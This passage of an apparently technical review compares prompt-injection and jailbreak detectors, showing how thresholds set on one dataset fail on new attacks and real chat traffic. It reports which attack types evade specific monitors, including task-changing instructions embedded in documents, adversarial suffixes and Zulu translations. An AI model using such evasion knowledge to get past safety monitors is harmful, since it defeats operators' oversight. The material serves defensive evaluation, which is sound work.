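Fomin also compared the Llama probe, tested on held-out datasets, with Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard (a Meta classifier for harmful content) and Llama 3.1 8B used as a yes-or-no judge. The table shows the percentage of texts each detector flagged, with the probe at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

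| Texts | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama judge | Probe at 0.5 | Probe at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 71.2 | 59.5 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 66.7 | 53.1 |
| Injections in tool responses | – | – | 21.5 | 99.2 | 91.5 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 79.2 | 68.7 |
| Mixed attack datasets | 54.5 | 38.8 | 73.8 | 83.3 | 74.9 |
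| Harmless texts (FPR) | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

On new datasets, raising the probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts its FPR from 6.8% to 3.7%, which is still far above a 1% limit. It also lowers the probe's detection of indirect injections from 66.7% to 53.1%.

Fomin also varied the judge's instructions on a smaller set of texts. Detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% at an FPR of 1.4% to 93% at an FPR of 18.9%. Detection was highest when Fomin instructed the model to act as a security analyst, and with those instructions the model flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

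At a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches many more indirect injections than Prompt Guard 2, but it also raises 17 times as many false alarms. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold until both had a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% of indirect injections and 20.4% of jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% and 48.5%. These results contradict Fomin's claim, in the paper's list of contributions, that the probe beats Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at matched FPR. The probe still beats Llama Guard, by 60.4% to 27.4%, when both have an FPR of 3.0%.

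## What happens to a frozen threshold when the attacks are new?

The most direct test is *Confidently Wrong*, a June 2026 preprint by Md Anas Biswas. Biswas chose one threshold for each of three detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 (86M and 22M). Without retraining the detectors, Biswas then applied the same thresholds to jailbreaks, indirect injections and harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

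The source data were 263 attacks and 399 harmless prompts from deepset, a public collection of standalone prompts. Biswas placed each threshold at the 99th percentile of the detector's scores on the harmless prompts, for a false-positive budget of 1%. There were three kinds of target data:

- A jailbreak collection has 396 jailbreaks and 398 harmless prompts.
- BIPIA supplied 778 emails and tables, and Biswas appended a single instruction to the end of a document to make an indirect injection. In 60 cases the instruction inserts a scam or misinformation. In the other 150 it changes the model's task without adding harmful content, for example by telling the model to translate its answer or encode it in Base64.
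- NotInject has 339 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in injections, such as "ignore". It has no attacks.

| Rate | Texts | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Source attacks | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Miss rate | Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Miss rate | Harmful injections | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Miss rate | Task-changing injections | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
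| FPR | Source prompts | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| FPR | Harmless prompts in the jailbreak set | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| FPR | BIPIA documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| FPR | NotInject | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

### A weak operating point before any shift

All three detectors miss more than half of the attacks even in the source data. Prompt Guard 2 22M catches only 43 of 263, a miss rate of 83.7%, which rises to 96.7% on task-changing injections. The source results alone would have given a developer good reason not to deploy it at this threshold.

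The thresholds are also very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for Prompt Guard 2 86M and 0.021 for Prompt Guard 2 22M. The common default of 0.5 would not have caught any more attacks.

Only about four harmless prompts determine each threshold, because 1% of 399 is four. If we treat the threshold as the fourth-highest harmless score and use the Beta distribution for sampling error, the true FPR falls between about 0.3% and 1.9% in nine cases out of ten, even on new prompts from the same source. Biswas gives a 95% interval of 48% to 61% for ProtectAI-v2's miss rate on the source attacks, but calculated it by resampling only the attacks and keeping the threshold fixed, so the real uncertainty is larger.

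Sampling error can't explain an FPR of 39.7% or 46.0%, though. Those are effects of the change in data.

### Lower miss rates and more false alarms

On jailbreaks, all three detectors miss far fewer attacks than on the source data. Biswas attributes this to their training, since jailbreaks are close to what these detectors were built to catch. Detection can therefore improve when the new attacks differ from those used to set the threshold but resemble those the detector was trained to catch.

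ProtectAI-v2's threshold transfers well here. It flags 1.3% of the harmless prompts and misses 13.6% of the jailbreaks. A threshold chosen on the jailbreak set's own harmless prompts gives almost the same miss rate, 14.1%. Prompt Guard 2 86M misses only 1.0% of the jailbreaks but flags 16.6% of the harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 6% of ProtectAI-v2's alarms would be real, compared with 0.6% of Prompt Guard 2 86M's.

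The same problem affects the harmful injections. At the frozen threshold, Prompt Guard 2 86M misses only 21.7% of them, largely because it exceeds the false-positive budget, flagging 14.5% of the clean documents. When Biswas reset the threshold to bring this down to 1%, the miss rate rose to 68.3%.

Biswas also concludes that reducing the size of Prompt Guard 2 makes it miss more attacks. On documents, however, he compared a larger model with a false positive rate (FPR) of 14.5% to a smaller one with an FPR of 2.7%, so part of the difference comes from the thresholds. Liu compared the two at an FPR of 1% on each benchmark and found no consistent advantage for the larger model. On AgentDojo, the larger model caught 69.4% of injections and the smaller one caught 60.9%, but on BIPIA the larger model caught 10.4% and the smaller one caught 31.7%.

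ProtectAI-v2's FPR of 46.0% on NotInject shows that meeting a false-positive budget on one collection of harmless prompts is little evidence of meeting it on another. NotInject is a stress test, so the figure doesn't mean that ProtectAI-v2 would block nearly half of ordinary users' prompts.

### Ranking and placement failures on task-changing injections

Biswas added a fourth detector by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, whether each input contained a prompt injection. He scored each input by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the next word, and chose the threshold on the same 399 harmless prompts. This judge missed 31.2% of the source attacks, the lowest rate of the four detectors. It missed 80.5% of the task-changing injections, more than ProtectAI-v2's 69.3%, but for a different reason.

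| Detector | AUROC | Injections flagged | Clean documents flagged | Miss rate after reset to 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.42 | 30.7% | 39.7% | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.62 | 30.7% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.58 | 3.3% | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen judge | 0.91 | 19.5% | 0.1% | – |

ProtectAI-v2 fails at ranking. Its AUROC is below 0.5, so clean documents tend to score higher than documents with an injection, and the detector flags clean ones more often. To keep false alarms at 1%, Biswas had to raise its threshold to 1.000 (after rounding), where it catches almost nothing. The table's reset thresholds are oracle thresholds for false alarms, so an operator could not have done better at that false-alarm rate.

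The judge has a placement failure. It ranks most injections above most clean documents, but its threshold is so high for this kind of text that only about one of the 778 documents exceeds it. The FPR is a tenth of the budget, so a lower threshold could catch more injections and stay within the budget. The same threshold is too low for the harmless prompts in the jailbreak set, where the FPR is 8.8%.

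Biswas calls the judge's result a pure calibration failure, which probably goes too far. He did not report its miss rate with a reset threshold, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a low FPR. If the two classes had normally distributed scores with equal spread, a judge with an AUROC of 0.909 would catch about 33% of injections at a 1% FPR, and would need an FPR of about 11% to catch 75%. Liu also tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on BIPIA, with an oracle threshold for a 1% FPR, and it caught only 14.9%. That test used a different instruction and a wider range of injections, including requests for unrelated harmless tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that moving the threshold would let the judge catch only some of the injections it misses.

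### How far the result extends

Biswas describes task-changing injections as a blind spot shared by all the detectors. Meta's narrow definition of an attack could partly explain this for Prompt Guard 2, since an email that ends by asking for a translation may not count as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions.

Liu's results also support a narrower reading, because Prompt Guard 2 86M can detect many indirect injections. At a 1% FPR on each benchmark, it caught 69.4% of the injections in AgentDojo and 57.9% of those in τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service agents. AgentDojo's attacks contain explicit commands to the model, which BIPIA's often lack. ProtectAI-v2 caught only 0.5% of injections in AgentDojo, 10.1% in τ-bench and 0.7% in BIPIA.

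The detectors also may not have seen every injection. Inputs were cut at 512 tokens, so an instruction at the end of a long document could have been cut off. Liu rules this out because the inputs had a median length of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206, but these lengths seem too short for emails and tables with an added instruction. He checked 250 texts, which is exactly his count of the attack strings in BIPIA, so he may have measured the instructions without their documents. The BIPIA inputs he found in another detector's training data had a median length of 715 characters, which fits well within 512 tokens. Truncation therefore probably affected a minority of cases at most.

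Many of the missed injections work. Biswas asked two small Qwen models to summarise each of the 210 documents with injections. The larger model followed the injected instruction in 41% of cases and the smaller one in 43%. Of the injections that succeeded against the larger model, ProtectAI-v2 had missed 64%, Prompt Guard 2 86M 60% and Prompt Guard 2 22M 97%. These shares are close to each detector's miss rate on all 210 injections, so the detectors were not much better at detecting the injections that worked than the rest.

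### The choice of source data

Biswas repeated the test with thresholds chosen on other harmless texts, each time for a 1% FPR. The table shows ProtectAI-v2's miss rates on two sets of attacks.

| Harmless texts used to set the threshold | Miss rate on deepset attacks | Miss rate on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| deepset prompts | 54.8% | 13.6% |
| Harmless prompts in the jailbreak set | 55.9% | 14.1% |
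| BIPIA documents | 82.5% | 58.1% |
| NotInject | 95.4% | 94.7% |

The detector and the attacks are the same in each column, and every threshold meets the same false-positive limit on the harmless texts used to set it. Yet the miss rate on jailbreaks ranges from 14% to 95%. A developer who chose NotInject for validation out of caution would have made the detector almost useless. Reporting that a threshold "was set for a 1% FPR" therefore means little without naming the harmless texts used to set it.

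Biswas also tried to predict which shifts would hurt the detectors' performance. He trained a classifier to distinguish the source attacks from each set of target attacks, assuming that easier separation means a larger shift. The AUROC was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every target, including the jailbreaks that the detectors handled well, so it confirmed that the attacks were different but did not help predict which shifts would hurt performance.

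### Severity

The main measure in the preprint is severity, which describes how low the scores of missed attacks are. If M is the set of attacks that score below the threshold and p is the score,

S = average of (1 − p) over the attacks in M.

A severity near 1 means the detector gave the missed attacks scores near 0. If an operator reads the score as a probability, each of these attacks looks almost certainly harmless. Severity does not depend on prevalence, because the calculation excludes harmless texts. Biswas reports severity only where a detector missed at least ten attacks.

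Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and every set of attacks, while miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. Biswas concludes that when these detectors miss an attack, they do so with near-total confidence, whatever the shift.

Much of this follows from the thresholds. A missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, so severity must exceed one minus the threshold. For Prompt Guard 2 86M, the threshold alone puts severity above 0.996, and the measured values are 0.998 and 0.999. Biswas acknowledges the problem and points out that missed attacks scored 0.001 to 0.007 on average, between two and thirty times lower than the threshold. But for a detector that gives 99% of harmless source prompts a score below 0.004, an attack that scores 0.002 isn't necessarily far from the boundary.

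The finding is more useful as a warning about how to handle uncertain cases. Some operators might send texts with scores near 0.5 to a human reviewer or a slower model. Biswas correctly argues that this would not help, because the missed attacks don't score near 0.5. An operator could instead review the texts that score just below the threshold, such as the highest-scoring 5% of harmless traffic. This might catch a fair number of the injections that the judge misses, since the judge generally ranks them above harmless texts. It would help little with ProtectAI-v2, which scores many clean documents higher than documents with injections.

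### Why a low calibration error can hide missed attacks

Researchers usually test probability calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort texts into bins by score, take the difference between the average score and the actual share of attacks in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of texts. Biswas calls this the pooled error because it includes both attacks and harmless texts, and compares it with an error calculated on the attacks alone.

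For Prompt Guard 2 86M on the harmful injections, the pooled calibration error is 0.062, which would pass as good in many evaluations, but the error on the attacks alone is 0.907. Averaged across the three detectors and both kinds of indirect injection, the pooled error is 0.146 and the error on the attacks alone is 0.915.

The pooled error is low because only 60 of the 838 texts are attacks. Biswas proves that m missed attacks with scores near 0 can add at most m/N to the pooled error of a test set with N texts. A detector that scored every text 0 would catch no attacks, yet its pooled error on this test set would be 60/838, or 0.072, only slightly worse than the measured 0.062. If one text in 1,000 were an attack, that detector's error would be 0.001. Pooled calibration error is therefore least useful for detecting missed attacks when attacks are rare, as they are for most operators.

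The error on attacks alone can be high even for a perfectly calibrated detector, because every text in the calculation is an attack and the error is therefore one minus the average score. If a detector gave all 838 texts a score of 0.072, its scores would match the true share of attacks exactly, but its error on the attacks would be 0.928. The error of 0.907 means that attacks received low scores, with an average of 0.093, but it does not by itself show that the scores are wrong as probabilities.

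The 60 harmful injections scored 0.093 on average, so at most 11 of them can have scored 0.5 or more. At the default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard 2 86M would therefore have missed at least 49 of them, compared with 13 at the frozen threshold of 0.004.

### Harmful wording and embedding in a document

To find out why the detectors miss indirect injections, Biswas varied the wording and the setting separately. Some instructions were harmful, and others were harmlessly worded attempts to change the task. He presented each one both alone and inside a document. The table shows average scores.

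| Detector | Frozen threshold | Task-changing, alone | Task-changing, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.021 | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Embedding an instruction in an email raises the average score in only one of the six comparisons, from 0.001 to 0.005, and lowers it in the other five. If the detectors detected that the instruction doesn't belong in an email, embedding it should raise the score.

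To test whether longer inputs caused the fall, Biswas also surrounded the task-changing instructions with either a coherent document or meaningless padding of the same length. ProtectAI-v2's average score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text and 0.600 with the same amount of padding, so length cannot explain this difference. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near 0 in both cases. But ordinary text doesn't always lower ProtectAI-v2's score, since the detector flags 39.7% of BIPIA's clean documents.

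Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the presence of an inserted instruction. This fits Prompt Guard 2 86M, which scores harmful instructions much higher in both settings. It fits ProtectAI-v2 less well, because that detector scores standalone instructions higher when their wording is harmless. The averages also don't translate directly into miss rates. ProtectAI-v2's average of 0.070 for embedded task-changing instructions is above its threshold of 0.028, but a few high scores could produce that average even if most of the texts score below the threshold. Biswas calls the experiment exploratory and says other researchers should repeat it on other detectors and data.

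### Thresholds chosen for F1

Freezing a threshold causes similar problems when developers choose it to maximise F1 rather than to meet a false-positive budget. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared detectors they had trained on texts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset. They chose each detector's threshold to maximise macro-F1 on 149 validation texts and then froze it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for detecting attacks and the F1 score for detecting harmless texts.

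The frozen thresholds were tested on three new sets, each with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. One pairs harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, another pairs injections with the harmless prompts in NotInject, and the third is the Qualifire benchmark, which has 3,986 texts. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over three random splits of the training data.

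| Detector | Source test set | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa with structural rules | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

One of the first two detectors applies logistic regression to the words and word pairs in a text, and the other applies it to a numerical summary of the text's meaning. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are fine-tuned encoders. The structural rules check for signs such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a fake system message, and a small additional model combines the results with RoBERTa's score.

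The encoders do best on the source test set and lose 0.18 to 0.32 on the new sets. The word-frequency detector does worst on the source test set but beats all the others on the set with NotInject. A developer choosing by source results would have picked one of the weaker detectors for that set. The source and target results are not fully comparable, because attacks make up 72% of the validation texts but 50% of the new sets, and both macro-F1 and the threshold that maximises it depend on this share. HarmBench and Alpaca may differ in style as well as harmfulness, which is the kind of dataset shortcut that Fomin examined.

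Some of the performance loss comes from where the threshold is set. On Qualifire, RoBERTa has a higher AUROC than the word-frequency detector (0.84 against 0.74) but a lower macro-F1 at its frozen threshold. On the set with NotInject, RoBERTa's accuracy at the frozen threshold is 66.6%. The study also reports that RoBERTa can catch 56.9% of attacks at a 10% false-positive rate, which on a balanced set means an accuracy of 73.5%. So a different threshold would have been about seven points more accurate.

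At strict FPR budgets, ranking is the larger problem. Akinrele and Gowda read the TPR at a 1% FPR from each test set's own results, so these figures use oracle thresholds. DeBERTa's TPR falls from 74% on the source test set to 34% on HarmBench and Alpaca, 35% on the set with NotInject and 10% on Qualifire. The source figure is rough because that test set has only 40 harmless texts, so one false alarm means an FPR of 2.5%.

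Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration causes much of the weakness at strict budgets, although they did not test this. They recommend trying temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits by a constant to make its probabilities more realistic. This could help an operator who uses the cost rule, but it doesn't change the order of the scores, so it wouldn't raise DeBERTa's 10%.

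They also tested ProtectAI-v2 as part of LLM Guard, a toolkit for screening prompts. Its macro-F1 was 0.72 on Qualifire, close to that of their own best detector, and 0.45 on the set with NotInject. The lower score agrees with Biswas's finding that ProtectAI-v2 flags nearly half of NotInject.

The frozen threshold can depend largely on chance. In *PIDS-Bench*, which also chooses thresholds by F1 on validation data, the threshold for a fine-tuned DeBERTa detector ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs that differed only in random seed. The benchmark also includes attacks in new subject areas. DistilBERT, a smaller encoder, caught only 43.5% of the attacks in texts about code but nearly all of them elsewhere.

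### Attackers who adapt

All of these results come from fixed collections of attacks. Attackers can adapt to a detector, so future attacks are not a random draw from past ones.

For ProtectAI-v2 on jailbreaks, Biswas gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 16.9% for the miss rate. The interval describes the uncertainty about other jailbreaks of the same kind, and collecting more of them would narrow it. It places no limit on the miss rate for jailbreaks that someone writes after learning what the detector blocks. Liu therefore treats the detection rates in that study as upper bounds.

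More elaborate statistical methods have the same limitation. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a method the defender has not seen. For each known attack method, the test compares a new prompt with a calibration sample and calculates a p-value, roughly the share of the sample that is at least as unusual as the prompt. If the prompt comes from that method, the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. The test raises an alarm only if recent prompts fit none of the known methods.

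This guarantee limits how often the test mistakes a known method for a new one. It requires new prompts from a known method to behave like fresh draws from the same distribution as the calibration sample. For the stream as a whole, Qian and colleagues also assume that prompts are independent between one change of method and the next. They further assume that the defender fixes every setting before the stream begins and independently of it. An attacker who adapts each prompt to the result of the last one violates the assumption that prompts are independent.

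There is no comparable guarantee that the test will detect a new attack method. The theoretical detection rate depends on how different the new prompts are from all the known ones, which the attacker controls. In experiments, the version of the test that uses only recent prompts detected 45.8% of unseen attack sources, and a version that uses the whole history detected 64.8%.

A false-positive budget is less exposed to adaptation, because ordinary users have no reason to evade the detector.

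## What happens when harmless traffic differs from the validation set?

Ordinary users' prompts can differ from the ones the developer used to set the threshold, even though these users aren't trying to evade the detector. The false positive rate at a given threshold depends only on how harmless texts score, so a developer could test against every known attack and still block far too many users.

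Most operators handle several kinds of harmless text at once. If kind i makes up a share w_i of the harmless traffic, and the threshold flags a share f_i of it, then

FPR = sum over i of (w_i × f_i).

The FPR can therefore change because texts of one kind score differently than before, or because the mix of kinds changes. *PIDS-Bench* reports the FPR at a threshold of 0.5 for four subject areas, with 250 harmless texts in each. A detector based on word frequencies flagged none of the medical texts, 0.4% of the code, 1.2% of the financial texts and 25.2% of the legal texts, which come from the European Court of Human Rights. If legal texts grow from 5% to 30% of such traffic and the other three kinds share the rest equally, the overall FPR rises from 1.8% to 7.9%, even though no text's score changes. The detector still caught 96.8% of attacks written in legal language, so a test of detection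 alone would have missed the high FPR on legal texts.

Curated instructions are usually short, clear and complete. Real chat also contains fragments, role-play, pasted text and questions about sensitive subjects. Application data combine a developer's instructions with material to process, so harmless text may contain legitimate commands to a model. Documents are longer and follow the conventions of their genre, which may be why ProtectAI-v2 flagged so many clean emails and tables at its frozen threshold in Biswas's test.

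Changing the layout of harmless prompts can also make a classifier flag more of them. *PIDS-Bench* wrapped harmless prompts in a structured data format, padded them with other text or put an official-looking prefix before them. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 45.3% of the altered prompts at its default threshold, compared with 21.6% of the set they came from. The prompts already discussed security or instructions to a model, so both rates are much higher than an operator should expect on ordinary traffic.

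### Thresholds set on curated instructions

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how a threshold set on curated instructions performs on real chat. Besides the linear probe and GradSafe, they tested HiddenDetect and MTK, which also read the protected model's internal activity. HiddenDetect compares a prompt's hidden states with a direction typical of refusals. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MTK, which compares each prompt with a bank of harmless and malicious examples at successive layers of the model. As a baseline, Tehabsim and colleagues added windowed perplexity, which looks for stretches of text to which a language model assigns low probability.

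They tested all five on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published jailbreaks. Some families append an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. Others translate the request into Zulu, split it into parts, reword it persuasively or have a second language model refine it.

Tehabsim and colleagues set two thresholds for each detector, both for a false-positive budget of 5%, using 200 Dolly prompts for one and about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat for the other. ToxicChat is a dataset that Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected from users of a public chatbot. Tehabsim and colleagues then measured the realized false-positive rate on 500 other ToxicChat prompts and on 500 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of harmless ToxicChat prompts that each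 detector flagged at its Dolly threshold.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

Of the 20 combinations, 19 exceed the budget, and MTK exceeds it by a factor of 2.3 to 5.4. On WildChat, 19 of 20 also exceed it, although HiddenDetect on Llama-3 does so by a single prompt out of 500.

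Some overrun is expected when a threshold is set on only 200 prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if chance were the only cause, the measured FPR would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. Sixteen of the 20 values in the table are higher, and most cases still exceed the bound after correction for the number of comparisons.

The Dolly sample was also smaller than the ToxicChat sample, which could have given the ToxicChat threshold an unfair advantage. But when Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one, the FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold. Hidden attacks in the WildChat data don't seem to explain the overrun either, because removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little.

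The remaining explanation is that Dolly prompts score lower than real prompts. MTK and the linear probe give them lower scores partly because 300 of the 800 harmless reference examples these methods use come from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues removed those examples from the validation sample, but the rest of Dolly resembles them. Similarity to the reference examples can't fully explain the problem, though, because windowed perplexity uses no reference examples and still exceeds its budget on every model. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly.

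### Synthetic conversations and real ones

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger failure, this time on whole conversations. The researchers adapted GradSafe to attacks that unfold over several messages by scoring every run of three consecutive user messages and giving the conversation the highest score. They compared 537 human-written jailbreak conversations with 183 harmless ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated about subjects such as cooking and travel, and chose the threshold with the best F1.

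This threshold flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations and 90.9% of 2,000 harmless conversations from WildChat. The misplaced threshold was not the only problem, because the detector's ranking also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.98 to 0.76. Even with a threshold chosen on the test data to allow a 10% FPR on WildChat, the detector caught only 40.0% of the attacks.

Part of the increase might come from conversation length. Most of the synthetic conversations have two user messages, while many of the WildChat ones are longer, and a detector that takes the highest of many scores has more chances to raise a false alarm. But Sheta and colleagues also tried a version that joins all the user messages and scores them once. It flagged 15.3% of the synthetic conversations and 90.7% of the real ones, so the number of scores can't be the main cause. The content of real chat, the length of the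 joined text, or both must also matter.

Attacks made up three quarters of the synthetic test set, so choosing the threshold by F1 favoured a low value, which made false positives more likely. Sheta and colleagues also found jailbreak templates and role-play tests of safety rules among the supposedly harmless WildChat conversations, and kept them because they are part of real traffic. Some of the flagged conversations may therefore be attacks, but attacks are very unlikely to account for nine in ten.

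A threshold can also fail when the model changes. Sheta and colleagues rebuilt GradSafe for Qwen2.5-7B but kept the threshold set on synthetic data for Llama 3.1. The FPR on WildChat ranged from 38.8% to 82.9%, depending on how much of the conversation the detector scored at once.

### What resetting costs

Resetting the threshold on real chat brings the false-positive rate (FPR) back near the budget but also reduces detection. The table shows this for Llama-2 in percentages, with detection averaged over the twelve jailbreak families and FPR measured on ToxicChat.

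| Detector | FPR, Dolly threshold | FPR, reset threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 5.4 | 96.5 | 57.0 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 4.0 | 95.4 | 70.5 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 4.4 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 4.4 | 62.0 | 48.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 6.0 | 34.3 | 25.2 |

Resetting the threshold lowers the linear probe's detection rate by about 25 percentage points and MTK's by almost 40. Their higher detection rates at the Dolly threshold came with about one false alarm for every four or five harmless prompts, so the drop doesn't mean that either detector got worse. An operator who reads that the linear probe catches 95.4% of jailbreaks at a 5% FPR won't get both rates at once on real chat.

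The ranking of the detectors also changes. MTK has the highest detection at the Dolly thresholds, but the linear probe and GradSafe catch more than MTK once all the detectors have an FPR near 5%. GradSafe's detection falls only about eight points on Llama-2 because its Dolly threshold was already close to the one that gives a 5% FPR. On Mistral, where its FPR had been 30.4%, its detection falls from 75.4% to 35.0%.

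MTK's detection rate can depend heavily on the harmless texts used to set its threshold. Zhang and colleagues report that MTK catches 95% of jailbreaks on Llama-2 at a 5% FPR on ordinary harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues came close to this with the Dolly threshold, at which MTK caught 39 of 42 prompts from nanoGCG, a suffix attack. With the ToxicChat threshold, it caught 18 of the 42. Tehabsim and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues also used ToxicChat in their main evaluation, but they couldn't reproduce that part exactly because the released software doesn't include the procedure for setting the threshold.

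Resetting the threshold can also increase detection when the old one was too strict. At its Dolly threshold, HiddenDetect on Mistral flagged 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts, about half the share the budget allowed. The reset raised its detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%, which is still very low.

### High AUROC with little detection

The average detection rate hides large differences between jailbreak families. On Llama-2 with the reset threshold, MTK detects 96.3% of jailbreaks collected from the internet but only 3.4% of requests translated into Zulu, although both families have an AUROC above 0.9. The average gives every family equal weight, including one with only 19 prompts, so it does not estimate how many attacks an operator would catch.

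SAA attacks, which combine a fixed template with an adversarial suffix, have an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2, yet MTK catches only 11.4% of them. The SAA prompts share the same underlying request and differ mainly in the suffix, so their scores plausibly lie close together. If they all had the same score, an AUROC of 0.942 would mean that 5.8% of harmless prompts score above the attacks. A threshold with an FPR of 5.4% would then catch none of the attacks, and a slightly lower threshold would catch all of them.

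The measurements are close to this extreme case. MTK's detection of SAA attacks rises from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%. If the harmless and attack scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with the same AUROC would catch about 73% of SAA attacks at an FPR of 5.4%.

Because the cluster is so narrow, detection depends heavily on chance. If a threshold is set on 1,000 harmless prompts with a 5% budget, its true FPR has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Two developers could set thresholds on different samples of the same traffic, and one might catch most SAA prompts while the other catches almost none. On Llama-3, where the AUROC is 0.918 and detection is 0.2%, the cluster seems to lie further below the threshold, and Tehabsim and colleagues describe this as a stable miss.

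Tehabsim and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on the SAA prompts all using the same request. They combined the template and suffixes with 850 different harmful requests, and MTK caught 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, but 99.9% on Mistral. Without the suffix, detection rose to 93.5% and 96.9% on the two Llama models, so the suffix hides requests that MTK would otherwise catch. They did not re-optimise the suffixes for the new requests, so some of these prompts may no longer work as jailbreaks.

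The pattern extends beyond MTK and SAA. Of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model, 11 have at least one family of 50 or more prompts where the AUROC is at least 0.85 but the detection rate is below 20%. Nine still do when SAA is excluded, mostly because of the Zulu translations.

### A budget of 1%

When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false at a 5% false positive rate (FPR), so Tehabsim and colleagues also used ToxicChat to set thresholds that allow a 1% FPR.

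At this budget, the best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama-3, catches 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK has a slightly higher mean AUROC on the same model (0.962 against 0.938) but catches only 17.4%, down from 74.2% at the 5% budget. Choosing between the two by AUROC would therefore favor MTK, even though it catches less than half as many attacks at this budget.

These figures are less certain than those for 5%. A 1% limit allows only five false alarms among 500 test prompts, and the realized FPR ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. MTK's relatively good result on Vicuna, 36.9%, was measured at an FPR of 2.0%. Tehabsim and colleagues also warn against using their results to rank detectors, because they had to adapt HiddenDetect to text-only models and GradSafe to every model except Llama-2.

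The simple perplexity baseline catches 17.1% of attacks on Llama-2 at the 1% FPR budget, more than MTK's 12.5%. It also catches every SAA prompt on three of the four models, while the internal detectors catch almost none. But it does badly on fluent attacks, so it is more useful alongside another detector. An operator who blocks a prompt when either of two detectors flags it must split the budget between them, because two thresholds with an FPR of 1% each can together flag up to 2% of harmless prompts.

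### How reference examples change the scores

Besides the validation data, some detectors depend on the reference examples with which they compare each prompt. MTK's bank holds 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. At each layer, MTK sorts them by their distance from the new prompt and looks at the k nearest harmless ones. If m_j malicious examples are nearer than the j-th harmless one, that harmless example has rank j + m_j, and the average rank is

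r = (k + 1)/2 + (m_1 + ... + m_k)/k.

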